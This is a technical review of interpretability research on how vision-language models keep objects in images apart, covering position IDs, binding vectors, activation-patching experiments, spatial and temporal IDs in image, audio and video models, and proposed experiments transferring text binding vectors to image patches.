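The colour words may matter only while the model processes the text. Once it has used "green" to connect the sphere's patches with P, it could answer the question from the patches and the letter alone. That would explain why replacing "green" with "yellow" afterwards made no difference in the factorizability test. Adding random vectors to the colour words also leaves accuracy at 1.00, so the table doesn't distinguish $\Delta_C$ from an arbitrary direction.

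A question whose answer depends on the colour words would be more informative, such as which colour the text gives for the object that contains P. If the colour words carry binding vectors, swapping those vectors should change the answer from green to red. The model could also get the colour from the image by finding the patches that match P. To prevent this, the image should show grey objects in known places, and the text should assign a colour to each place.

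### What varied locations would settle

In Saravanan and colleagues' images, an object's place and its order among the patches always change together. Three possible places would be enough to separate place from order. In the comparisons below, the researcher subtracts the sphere's activations in the first image from those in the second and averages the differences over many shapes and colours.

| First image | Second image | What changes for the sphere |
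|---|---|---|
| Sphere left, cube right | Sphere right, cube left | Place and order |
| Sphere left, cube right | Sphere middle, cube right | Place |
| Sphere middle, cube right | Sphere middle, cube left | Order |

The first row is the existing design. If only vectors from the second row could reverse the answers in new images, the model would be using location. If only vectors from the third row could, it would be using the order of the objects. Vectors from both rows might work, since Cui and colleagues find that the vision encoder represents both absolute and relative position, while the language model mostly adds relative position.

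Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, have already used much of this method on three VLMs, for questions about whether one object is left or right of another. Their objects trade places, and some of their scenes contain three objects. For each object, they subtract the mean activation $\mu_\rho$ of all objects with the same attributes $\rho$, such as "red circle", and then average over objects at the same location $\pi$:

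$$\mathrm{ID}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[h - \mu_\rho \mid \text{location} = \pi\big].$$

One could compute these location vectors in LLaVA-OneVision and use them in the Shapes task instead of $\Delta_O$. If they reversed the answers equally well, there would be little reason to think that the patches carry a separate binding vector.

Another approach is to remove the location information that the encoder supplies. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell considerably but stayed above chance (one in three), and the language model formed its own order code in its middle layers. After this replacement, swapping only the squares' tokens did change the answers. If object vectors in the Shapes task still worked after such a replacement, the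 language model must have created at least part of the code itself.

An experimenter could also put the text before the image. Patches could then get an index from the order in which the text mentions the objects, and the experimenter could vary that order independently of the objects' locations. A vector that tracked the order of mention would be much more like the binding vectors found in text.

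Any of these experiments should include more than two objects. With only two, a code for "left or right" would explain the results as well as an index would, and any wrong answer after swapping the vectors would match the predicted one. With three, the researcher could rotate the vectors among the objects and check whether the model picks the specific letter expected from that rotation.

### The search for replications

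No published study appears to have repeated the full set of tests on another VLM. Saravanan's master's thesis, *Towards understanding Compositionality in Vision-Language Models* (2025), presents the same experiments with the same numbers. *Uncovering Grounding IDs* (2025) cites the result as an extension of binding IDs to images, but the citation adds no new evidence.

The closest follow-up, *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026), reuses the Shapes task and varies the languages of the text and the question. With both in English, accuracy is 0.995 on a LLaVA-OneVision model and 1.000 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So a second VLM can do the task, but this doesn't show that it uses the same mechanism.

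On LLaVA, they also swap the complete activations of the two objects at one layer and measure how much the score of the correct letter falls. It falls most around layer 15 when the text and question share a language. However, a complete activation contains an object's content as well as any marker, and the rest of the model then recomputes its activations. The swap could therefore change how the model forms the link in the first place, so it shows which layers matter but doesn't isolate a binding vector.

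The link is weaker across some languages. When the text is in Mandarin and the question is in Arabic, the LLaVA model's accuracy is 0.900, and the average gap between the log probabilities of the two letters falls to 2.80, from 5.45 in English. Part of this drop may have little to do with binding, because Arabic prompts are longer, and 12 per cent of them exceeded the context limit even when the text and question were both in Arabic. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never scored below 0.950 in any combination of English, French, Mandarin and Arabic.

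*Who Says What* (2026) reports a related scheme in models that process video with sound, which use one index for an event's place in the picture and another for its time. This supports the idea of content-independent indices outside text, but the study doesn't repeat the Shapes interventions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a good model for replicating them because it already solves the task and its vision encoder differs from LLaVA's. A difference vector that worked in Qwen would show that the result doesn't depend on LLaVA's encoder.

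## How do vision-language models keep the objects in an image apart?

Vision-language models seem to keep objects apart mainly by their positions in the image. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports that a model first computes an object's position, then uses it to look up the object's colour and shape. The code for this position, called the position ID, is like a binding ID in that it doesn't depend on what the object is, and the model appears to add it to the object's features. But it encodes location in space, whereas binding IDs in short texts mostly encode order of mention.

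The evidence comes from seven open models. In one experiment, position IDs measured on one task also work in another. Position IDs help explain why models confuse objects that share a colour or shape.

### Three steps to name a missing object

In the main task, the model receives an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that lists all but one of them. If the image contains a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the caption might read "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model should continue with "green triangle".

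The researchers say that this requires binding, but a model could also get the answer by elimination, since green and triangle are the only features that the caption leaves out. The case for position IDs therefore rests on the model's activations, not on its correct answers. The researchers propose that three sets of attention heads work in sequence:

1. ID retrieval heads act at the words that describe an object. They use its colour and shape to find its patches, and bring back its position ID.
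2. ID selection heads act at the last word of the caption. They use the IDs of the objects already in the caption to select the ID of the missing one.
3. Feature retrieval heads also act at the last word. They use the selected ID to find the right patches and fetch the colour and shape.

To see when each kind of information appears, the researchers compare activations across many images. For every pair of images, they compute how similar the activations are and how close together the two objects are:

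$$S_{\text{position}}(t_1,t_2) = 1 - \frac{D(t_1,t_2)}{\max D}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the object's place in image $t_1$ and its place in image $t_2$. If the two sets of similarities correlate strongly, the activations encode position. A similar comparison, based on shared colours and shapes, tests for features. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the results line up with the layers of the heads that the researchers later identified by patching:

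| Stage | Where it acts | Layers where the information is clearest | Layers with most of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Description of an object | 14–17 (position) | 12–16 |
| ID selection | Last word | 18–21 (position) | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | Last word | 23–26 (features) | 20–27 |

A plot of the last word's activations shows the same change. At layer 19, they cluster by the missing object's position, regardless of its colour and shape, but by layer 27 they cluster by colour and shape instead.

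### How patching isolates each set of heads

The researchers identify the heads by patching their outputs from one image to another. For example, an orange triangle is on the left, a purple triangle is on the right, and the caption mentions only the orange one. The model should answer "purple". Each set of heads has its own test:

| Heads | Second image | Where to patch | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
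| ID retrieval | The triangles trade places | Words describing the orange triangle | Orange |
| ID selection | The triangles trade places | Last word | Orange |
| Feature retrieval | The purple triangle becomes pink | Last word | Pink |

In the ID retrieval test, the orange triangle in the caption receives the ID for the right-hand side, so the model treats the left-hand side as missing from the caption and retrieves the object there, which is the orange triangle again. In the ID selection test, the patch directly supplies the left-hand side as the place to describe.

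The tests also separate selection from feature retrieval. When the triangles swap positions, the missing one is purple in both images, so a head that carries only its colour would carry the same information for both. The ID doesn't change when purple becomes pink, because the triangles stay in the same positions.

For each head, the researchers measure how far patching moves the model from the original answer $a$ to the predicted answer $a^{*}$:

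$$s = \big(M(c^{*})[a^{*}] - M(c^{*})[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^{*}] - M(c)[a]\big).$$

$M(c)[a]$ is the score, or logit, the model gives answer $a$ in the original run, and $c^{*}$ is the patched run. They average this over 50 samples for each test.

Both position tests predict that the model will repeat the object in the caption, but a patch that simply disrupted the model's record of what the caption had covered might have the same effect. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by using rows of three squares and asking about the square to the left or right of the middle one. In one example, the correct answer is red, the color of the left square. They patch in the last word's activations from a run on another image, where the correct answer is black, the color of the right square.

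In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching up to layer 19 leaves the answer red. At layers 20 to 22, the model answers blue, the colour on the right in the original image, so the patch has transferred a position. From layer 23, it answers black, so the patch has transferred the colour itself. The other four models show the same three phases. However, the answer is always at one end of the row, so a code for left and right would be enough to locate it.

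### Place in the image or place among the objects?

A position ID could be absolute, recording an object's place in the whole image, or relative, recording its place among the other objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* tests this using a three-by-three grid with four objects grouped in one corner. The centre of the grid always contains an object, which is the group's lower-right member when the group is at the top left and its upper-left member when the group is at the bottom right. The central object's ID would stay the same under an absolute code but change with the group's position under a relative one.

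The Qwen models clearly rely more on the relative code than the absolute one, as does Idefics2-8B, which the researchers also tested. The difference is smaller in the LLaVA models, perhaps because of their position embeddings or smaller training set. The researchers confirm the pattern by patching an ID into an image where two objects are missing from the caption, one matching the ID's absolute place and the other its relative place. Their general conclusion that position IDs are relative therefore fits Qwen better than LLaVA.

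Cui and colleagues find evidence of both codes in the vision encoder by shifting a row of three squares so that the same place in the image is the right end of one row and the left end of the other. A linear classifier trained on both rows identifies each square's place in its row with about 99 per cent accuracy from layer 10 of Qwen2-VL's encoder, which absolute location alone couldn't explain. But when they train the classifier on one row and test it on the other, its accuracy is never above 60 per cent in Qwen2-VL or 10 per cent in Gemma-3-4b. The classifier evidently relies on absolute location when the training data allow it.

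### Swapping position IDs in seven models

Swapping position IDs should work, as it does with binding vectors. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* tests this on 200 photorealistic computer-generated images, each showing two animals of different colours, such as a red dolphin and a white camel. The backgrounds are a beach, a salt desert and a museum. The animals' exact positions vary, but one is always clearly on the left.

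The method is a mean intervention on the output of a head, which replaces the original ID's average vector $d_o$ with the target's $d_t$:

$$\tilde{o}_h = o_h + \alpha\,(d_t - d_o).$$

Here $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For the feature retrieval heads, the edit changes the queries instead, because these heads should use the ID to search the image.

The edit succeeded in more than 79 per cent of cases for each of the three sets of heads in all seven models. The models were Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion). The scheme doesn't seem to depend on model size within this range.

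The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers report the best results from many combinations of strength and number of heads. With only two animals, a model whose search fails might also name the other animal's colour by chance. The researchers didn't compare the ID vectors with random vectors, a test that would show how often that happens.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the colour of a named shape and swapped the IDs in the keys of two objects' image patches. The feature retrieval heads search these keys. An early version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports success rates of 93 to 99 per cent in Qwen2-VL with four objects. The swap worked far less well in layers before the feature retrieval heads, as expected if those heads are the ones that use the keys.

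The final version repeats this successfully in six models. The researchers edit the keys before the model applies its rotary embeddings, so the effect must come from position information already in the patches. They also double the difference vector. If the ID were exactly the vector they measured, adding the difference once would complete the swap and adding it twice would overshoot. The result is therefore better evidence for the vector's direction than for its length, although the early version did not double the difference.

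### Which parts carry over to other tasks?

The strongest evidence that the model reuses the vectors themselves comes from questions about spatial relations, such as which colour is directly to the left of a given object. The researchers measured the selection heads' average output for each place in the caption task. They then added twice the average for the correct place to the same heads while the model answered the spatial question. This improved accuracy in five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision, already answered almost perfectly.

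This transfers vectors between tasks within a model, much as Feng and Steinhardt inserted vectors from food sentences into sentences about capitals. But the researchers only add the ID of the right place, without first removing the model's own ID. A stricter test would add the ID of a wrong place and check whether the model names the colour at that place.

Kang and colleagues provide related evidence from 11 models, using vectors that they call spatial IDs. These are in the activations at the word for an object, such as "dog" in a question about a dog. To measure them, they place synthetic objects in a four-by-four grid and ask whether each object is present. If $\phi(o;i,j)$ is the activation at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, the spatial ID is

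$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\Big[\phi(o;i,j) - \bar{\phi}(o)\Big],$$

where $\bar{\phi}(o)$ is the average over all 16 cells and $N$ is the number of objects.

Kang and colleagues then insert these vectors into questions about real photographs, such as whether one object is to the left of another. In the median model, this reversed which of "left" and "right" was more likely in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with 29.5 per cent for random vectors of the same length. Both the images and the question had changed, so the vectors transfer fairly widely. But they are scaled to five times the length of the activation, which may be why even random vectors changed so many answers.

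In other experiments, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* always uses the heads found with coloured shapes, but the vectors may come from elsewhere. In the study of animals, it is unclear whether the vectors for left and right came from those shapes. In an experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the vectors come from other COCO photographs.

The COCO vectors may not represent places in the image. A model lists the objects in a photograph, and the researchers average the selection heads' outputs from just before it names the first one. They then insert this average while the model lists the objects in other photographs, just before it names the second object, and predict that it will name the first object again. But the first object can be anywhere in the photograph, so the average could mean "the first object to mention", which would be an order code much like the ones in text.

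The heads also matter for counting. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 2,560 attention heads, and setting the outputs of the 250 highest-scoring ones to zero lowered its accuracy at counting three to eight objects to 0 per cent. Its accuracy stayed close to 70 per cent when the researchers instead zeroed the 500 lowest-scoring heads. Guessing among the six possible counts would give about 17 per cent accuracy, so a score of zero suggests that the model could no longer complete the task. The prompt asked it to list the objects before counting them, and it may have failed at the listing step.

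The evidence shows only that the general scheme recurs across models. The researchers find the heads and measure the IDs separately in each model, and no one swaps vectors between models.

### Two sources of position information

Cui and colleagues measure how much position information comes from the vision encoder, which the experiments on heads don't show. They remove the objects' order from the encoder's output by substituting tokens from images of single centred objects and from an empty image.

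This removes much of the models' accuracy. In the table, each cell gives the accuracy before and after, and guessing would give 0.33.

| Model | Coloured squares | Coloured shapes | Pictures of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

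Most scores stay above chance, probably because the language model forms its own order code, which affects Qwen2-VL-7B's answers in layers 11 to 20. The drop in accuracy may overstate how much the models normally rely on the encoder, because the language model also has to process an unnatural combination of tokens from several images.

Pixtral seems to be an exception. Swapping whole strips of its image has an effect only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where its language model forms an order code. Removing the encoder's signal doesn't consistently lower its accuracy. Cui and colleagues suggest that Pixtral relies on the language model's weaker code, which would explain its poor scores on these tasks. But Pixtral answers 90 per cent of their questions about real photographs correctly, so if they are right, the weaker code must be good enough for most of those questions.

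In the other models, the position information in the background forms strips. Cui and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a square's place, and it gives the background in line with a square the same label as the square. In Gemma, the strips exist before the encoder's first attention layer, so they can't yet contain anything about the squares. They arise because the encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, and patches in the same column have similar vectors. In Qwen2-VL, the strips form over the first five to ten layers, as attention mixes in position through rotary embeddings.

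The key swaps in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* changed answers by editing only the objects' own patches, whereas Cui and colleagues also had to swap the background strips. This may be because the questions differed. A model may use the layout of the whole image to answer a question about left and right, but it only needs to find a named shape's patches to retrieve its colour. The key swaps also act only in the layers with feature retrieval heads. Running both interventions on the same questions could show whether the questions explain the difference.

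### Strengthening position information in photographs

If a model fails on a photograph because its position information is weak, strengthening that information should help. Cui and colleagues test this by adding the classifier's directions for left and right, or above and below, to every image token. They ask each question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time, and count the model as correct only if both answers are right.

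The results depend on how the strength of the addition is chosen. The table gives the share of failures corrected, with the result for random directions in brackets.

| Choice of strength | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each question | 40% (10%) | 55% (13%) |
| One value for all questions | 27% (8%) | 43% (13%) |

The top row is an upper limit, because choosing the best strength for each question requires knowing the right answer. With a single strength chosen on some failures and tested on others, the addition corrects 15 of 62 failures in Gemma and 18 of 52 in Qwen, about twice as many as random directions. For left and right in Gemma, it corrects only 9 of 41, compared with 7 for random directions. The effect is much clearer on What'sUp, a set of staged photographs, where the addition corrects 78 of 134 held-out failures in Gemma, compared with 17 for random directions.

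The directions also transfer between datasets and between spatial axes. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions measured on What'sUp correct 48 per cent of left–right failures on COCO, about the same as directions measured on COCO. Directions for left and right correct 33 per cent of failures about above and below, almost as many as the vertical directions. Cui and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a code for "first" and "second".

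However, it isn't clear that the method amplifies the order signal, as its name implies. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between left and right unchanged. Later layers could still rely more on position as a result, which might also explain why horizontal directions help with vertical questions. The failures occur mainly in small models. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B already answer at least 96 per cent of the COCO questions correctly.

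### Why similar objects get mixed up

A binding error combines features of different objects. For example, a model might report a blue circle in an image of a blue square and a red circle. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* links these errors to the retrieval of position IDs. Suppose an image contains a red square, a red circle and a blue square. To retrieve the red square's position ID, an attention head must find patches that match both "red" and "square". The other two objects each match one of these features, so the head may retrieve a mixture of all three position IDs.

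A simple invented model illustrates the problem. Suppose that each matching feature adds 2 to an object's score and that attention follows the usual softmax rule. If $m_j$ is the number of features that object $j$ shares with the description and $p_j$ is its position ID, the head retrieves

$$\sum_j w_j\,p_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{2m_j}}{\sum_k e^{2m_k}}.$$

| Objects in the image | Objects sharing one feature with the target | Attention on the target |
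|---|---|---|
| 4, all different colours and shapes | 0 | 95% |
| 4, from two colours and two shapes | 2 | 78% |
| 9, all different colours and shapes | 0 | 87% |
| 9, from three colours and three shapes | 4 | 62% |

The researchers use these same four kinds of image. When objects share features, position information is weaker, both at the words that describe an object and at the last word, and the models make more mistakes.

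To test whether the weaker IDs cause the mistakes, the researchers average the selection heads' outputs for each place over images with distinct objects. They insert these averages when the model describes images with shared features:

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with inserted IDs | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
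| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy improves in every model, so faulty IDs cause some of the errors. But at least half of the gap remains, even though the inserted ID gives the model the right place. Either the averages are poor substitutes for a precise ID, or many errors arise later, when the model retrieves the features. LLaVA-1.5-7B improves least, and the researchers note that its IDs are probably less precise even for distinct objects.

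In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trace the interference to how models represent features. A model could have a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, so that the codes for a green L and a green T would have nothing in common. Or it could build each object's code from reusable parts for colour and shape, so that objects sharing a feature would have partly similar codes. They compare activations for single objects with the pattern expected from each scheme. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the activations have a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern for reusable parts and 0.63 with the pattern for separate codes, and reusable parts also fit better in two other models.

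They then show Qwen2.5-VL-7B images with one target and 49 other objects. About a third of these share the target's colour, a third share its shape, and the rest share neither. The model attends more to objects that share a feature with the target than to the others, much as in the invented example. They don't alter this attention to see whether the errors disappear, and they don't measure position IDs, so the connection to faulty ID retrieval remains an inference.

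To fix this, they train the model to write down each object's coordinates before describing it. After this training, the model attends much less to irrelevant objects. Models trained on images with up to 10 objects also count 11 to 15 well if they write coordinates, whereas a model trained to answer directly falls to 0 per cent on the larger counts. Replacing the coordinates with dots works less well, so the longer answer alone doesn't explain the improvement. Writing the coordinates may help because it puts each object's position into the text and lets the model deal with one object at a time.

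### How position IDs differ from binding IDs

Position IDs and binding IDs are both independent of content. With both, adding and subtracting average vectors changes which object or entity the model retrieves. The early version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* compares its swaps to Feng and Steinhardt's additive formula.

Binding vectors in text and position IDs in images solve somewhat different problems. In a sentence, "Bob" and "Thailand" are separate words, so the model needs matching markers to connect them. In an image, the red and the squareness of a red square are in the same patches, which already keeps them together to some extent. The position ID works more like an address that later heads use to find the right patches. An object also covers several patches, and the model has to treat them as one object.

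A place in the image is also available from the start, whereas a model has to work out for itself that Bob came second. Kang and colleagues argue that spatial IDs are roughly a linear transformation of the model's position encodings $\psi$:

$$\Delta(i,j) \approx M\Big[\psi(i,j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{p}\psi(p)\Big],$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix and the sum covers all cells of an $m \times m$ grid. A fit with only three dimensions explains about 85 per cent of the variance or more. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* acknowledges the connection with position encodings, but points out that nothing in the architecture makes a model group an object's patches or assigns the three sets of heads their jobs.

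Space and order differ less when objects are in a row. The language model's relative code ranks the objects as left, middle and right, much like first, second and third in a text, but the model gets this ranking from the image rather than from the sequence of words.

The researchers also say that the three sets of heads are "a different circuit altogether" from the symbolic circuit that Yang and colleagues found in text models in 2025. The text circuit continues abstract patterns by turning words into variables and back, while the visual one picks out objects in a scene. But this comparison doesn't include the heads that match people to countries, so it leaves open whether a model uses any of the same components to bind entities in text and objects in images.

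## Does binding learned in text carry over to images, or the reverse?

Training on images can change how a model binds words in text, but nobody appears to have shown that a binding vector measured on text works at image patches. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on text, then images, then text again, and accuracy on long text-only lists rose from 37.2 to 69.5 per cent. A way of solving the task seems to have carried over, since the experiment didn't move any vectors between images and text.

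A model can use similar binding codes for text and images without using the same code for both, just as it can for two text tasks. To show that it uses the same code, an experimenter has to measure the code in one modality and insert it in the other.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has separate encoders for images and text. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, report that each encoder's output contains enough information to recover which concepts belong to the same object. Yet these pairings have little effect when CLIP compares an image with a caption. They attribute this to the complicated way CLIP combines concepts, which probably keeps the two encoders from learning a shared binding mechanism.

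### Adding images to a text task

In Buzeta and colleagues' task, a context presents coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, in either text or an image. A text list then assigns an item to each shape, and a text question gives only a colour. To find the item for "red", the network has to connect red with the circle and the circle with its item.

The networks have 12 layers and a residual stream of only 128 dimensions. Their training has six steps:

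1. Text contexts, starting with two pairs and building up to eight, in shuffled order.
2. The same task with 100 noise tokens after each pair. The network can't attend to these tokens, but they accustom it to larger position numbers.
3. A simpler text task, in which the network names the shape for a given colour or the colour for a given shape.
4. Image contexts, which one of three frozen encoders converts into patch tokens.
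5. A mixture of 20 per cent image tasks and 80 per cent text tasks.
6. Text alone, with the full vocabulary of 216 colours and 216 shapes.

Buzeta and colleagues say that no training context had more than eight objects. They then tested the networks on longer text lists, so the scores measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Training | Average accuracy on longer lists | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
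| Step 1 | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Steps 1 to 6 | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Steps 1 to 6, then more noise tokens | 83.6% | – |

The first row averages four networks. The third row averages 11 runs, because each of the four networks continued with each of three encoders and one of those 12 runs failed.

### From positions to content

Buzeta and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift from positional binding to binding by content, which they call symbolic and which corresponds to lexical retrieval. Using the same kind of patching as *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that in the final layer, the text-only networks followed position almost exclusively, while the image-trained ones mainly followed content. Networks trained only with noise tokens remained mostly positional.

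To trace the steps, they blocked attention between particular tokens and trained classifiers to detect what each token's activations contained. They found three circuits:

| Circuit | What the item's token receives | What the answer token looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of its shape in the context | The place of the queried colour in the context |
| Colour as key | The colour of its shape | The queried colour |
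| Shape as key | Its shape | The shape that has the queried colour |

In the positional circuit, "red" in the question and "circle" in the second list are each matched to the first pair in the context. The circle's item and the answer token then both carry the index "first". Classifiers find almost no colour information at the shape tokens, so the network apparently never represents a red circle as a unit. The circuit fails on long lists because training never included a ninth or tenth pair.

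In both content-based circuits, the shape's token in the context first receives the shape's colour. All the image-trained runs show this step, but the circuit they use afterwards depends on the encoder and the random seed.

Only the positional circuit resembles a binding ID, because the colour and the item share an index that doesn't depend on what they are. It works even when the two lists are in different orders. The content-based circuits instead copy a colour or shape, which difference vectors can't capture. Image training therefore seems to have moved these networks away from binding vectors.

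### Was it the images?

The noise tokens test whether the networks improved simply because they were trained on larger position numbers. An image can take up 196 tokens, far more than eight pairs of words. Noise tokens alone raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent, accounting for well over half of the total improvement. The remaining gap of 12 points has a standard error of about 7.6 if the groups are independent, though they aren't quite, because the image-trained networks started from the same four text networks. Even so, the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for a separate effect of images. The consistent change of circuit is stronger evidence that something besides position numbers mattered.

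The effect could still come from training other than the images. The image-trained networks had also practised naming the shape for a given colour, which directly rewards connecting the two, and they had more text training. Li and Webb's larger network had high accuracy on its pattern task long before it responded to swapped patterns, so further training can change a network's mechanism after accuracy has levelled off. A better control would go through all six steps with text contexts in place of the images, but Buzeta and colleagues don't report one.

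Buzeta and colleagues' explanation for the effect of images is also uncertain. They suggest that position stops being useful because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image. But the pairs in the text were in random order too, and the networks still used position as an index. The networks could have done the same with images by locating the red patches and the circle, then matching the two locations. Pretrained vision-language models seem to use position IDs in much this way. Another possibility is that content is easier to use in images because an object's patches already contain both its colour and its shape. Buzeta and colleagues leave the question of which properties of images cause the change to later work.

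### What a vision-language model inherits

Most vision-language models start from a trained language model, so one might expect them to inherit its binding code. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions. In one text-only retrieval test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 per cent and Qwen3-8B 62.6 per cent. They also measured how strongly each model relied on content relative to position, at the layer where patching had the largest effect:

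| Generation | Language model | Vision-language version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

A ratio above 1 means that content has more influence than position. Every vision-language version has a higher ratio than its language model, but the first two differences are small. Unlike the small text-only networks, the language models already had ratios above 1, so the vision-language versions did not switch from relying more on position to relying more on content. The training of these released models may also differ in ways unrelated to images.

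Binding vectors from a language model may therefore not work as well in its vision-language version, even on text. If the vision-language version relies more on content, the same vectors might have less effect on its answer.

Other information does survive the change. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied task vectors, which encode what a model should do, such as naming a country's capital. The task vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and its language model had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and those of Idefics2 and its language model 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. On image questions, the language models' task vectors worked slightly better than the vision-language models' own. The same experiment would be straightforward to run with binding vectors, because a vision-language model and its language model have matching residual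 streams.

### Reference images and prompts in FLUX.2

The image generator FLUX.2 can edit a reference image according to a written instruction, and its text, reference and output tokens all attend to one another. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) asked how the reference affects the output. They used 2,875 editing tasks with instructions that never name the property of interest. For example, the reference might be plain red and the instruction "draw a chair in this color".

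In one experiment, the text tokens' activations from an edit were copied into a new run that had no reference and an empty prompt. The reference's colour appeared in all the new images and its style in 92 per cent, but a person's identity never did.

They then blocked attention to the reference from either the text tokens or the output tokens. In a third experiment, they copied text activations between two edits with the same instruction but different references. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the results.

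| Property | Lost when text can't attend to the reference | Lost when the output can't attend to the reference | Transferred by copying text activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86% | 13% | 92% |
| Style | 97% | 16% | 88% |
| Person's identity | 46% | 77% | 1% |

Colour and style mostly reach the output through the text tokens, whereas identity mostly comes directly from the reference. Blocking the text route still destroyed identity in 46 per cent of cases, although Ge and colleagues say that identity bypasses the text completely. The text route carries information mainly in padding, the filler tokens after the instruction. Copying only the padding transferred colour in 85 per cent of cases, while copying only the instruction's tokens transferred it in 0.4 per cent.

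Ge and colleagues use "binding" to mean that the model links a reference image to a prompt. A plain red reference has only one colour to pass on, so the padding could simply contain "red". A test of binding as this report uses the term would use a red cup and a blue plate, and check whether the copied activations preserve which colour belongs to which object. The study is good evidence that visual information passes through text tokens, but it doesn't show that the model uses binding IDs to keep objects apart.

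### Separate codes for sound and vision

Studies of audio and video have found codes for time that resemble the codes for place in images. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) examined three models that answer questions about recordings. They took the activations at the name of a sound, such as "footsteps", subtracted the average for that kind of sound, and then averaged the results across events at similar times. The resulting vectors, called temporal IDs, lie along a curve, ordered from the start of a recording to its end.

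Primus and Widmer measured these vectors on artificial recordings and used them to change a model's answers about real ones. When they used the vectors to move a sound's represented position towards the opposite end of the recording, the model's answer to whether it came before or after another sound flipped in 71 to 84 per cent of cases. This didn't reliably shift the model's estimate of when the sound began, so exact timing probably depends on something else. Kang and colleagues found similar temporal IDs in video models, where vectors for later frames made the answer "after" more likely.

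*Who Says What* shows more directly how two modalities connect. In its test videos, four animals in different corners of the screen each name a country. The models index the words by when they occur and the animals by where they are. To identify which animal said "Japan", a model finds the time index for that word, converts it into a place index, and retrieves the animal at that place.

The main experiments give the model the other three pairings first, so it could also find the last animal by elimination. Without those pairings, the models often fail, apparently because they have trouble converting the first index into the second. The first index is nearly as clear as before, while the second is much weaker. *Who Says What* also reports that inserting the correct second index improves accuracy, whereas inserting the first has little effect. A model can thus link sound and vision without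 a common index, as long as it can convert one index into the other. Text and images might be connected in the same way.

### Putting a text vector on image patches

No published study appears to have measured binding vectors on sentences and inserted them at the image patches of the same model, or done the reverse. Such an experiment could show whether the model uses the same binding code for images as for text.

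The Shapes task would be a good starting point, because Saravanan and colleagues have already shown that vectors measured on its images can change the answers. Suppose an image contains three objects and the text below assigns each a letter. A text-only version would describe the same kinds of objects in words and provide difference vectors $\Delta_T(k)$ at those words. If $\Delta_O(k)$ are the image's own difference vectors, the experimenter would change the activations at the patches of object $k$ to

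$$Z_{O_k}^{*} = Z_{O_k} - \Delta_O(k) + s\,\Delta_T(\pi(k)).$$

Here $\pi$ rotates the three indices, and $s$ scales the text vectors to about the same length as the image vectors. The letters keep their original markers. If text and images use closely corresponding codes, the model should give the first object the second object's letter, the second the third's, and the third the first's.

An easier version would also erase the markers on the letters, then put text vectors on both the patches and the letters. Success would show that the model can use text markers at image patches, but not that it normally does.

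Random vectors of the same length would show whether any large change to the patches could produce the predicted answers. Kang and colleagues needed this control for their spatial IDs, because random vectors changed many answers too. A second control would use vectors for image location, measured by moving objects while keeping their order the same. Assuming that random vectors fail and the image's own vectors work, the results would have these likely explanations:

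| Text vectors | Location vectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Fail | Text and images share a code that is separate from location |
| Fail | Work | The patches use location, and text has its own code |
| Work | Work | The two codes overlap, so that "first" resembles "left", for example |
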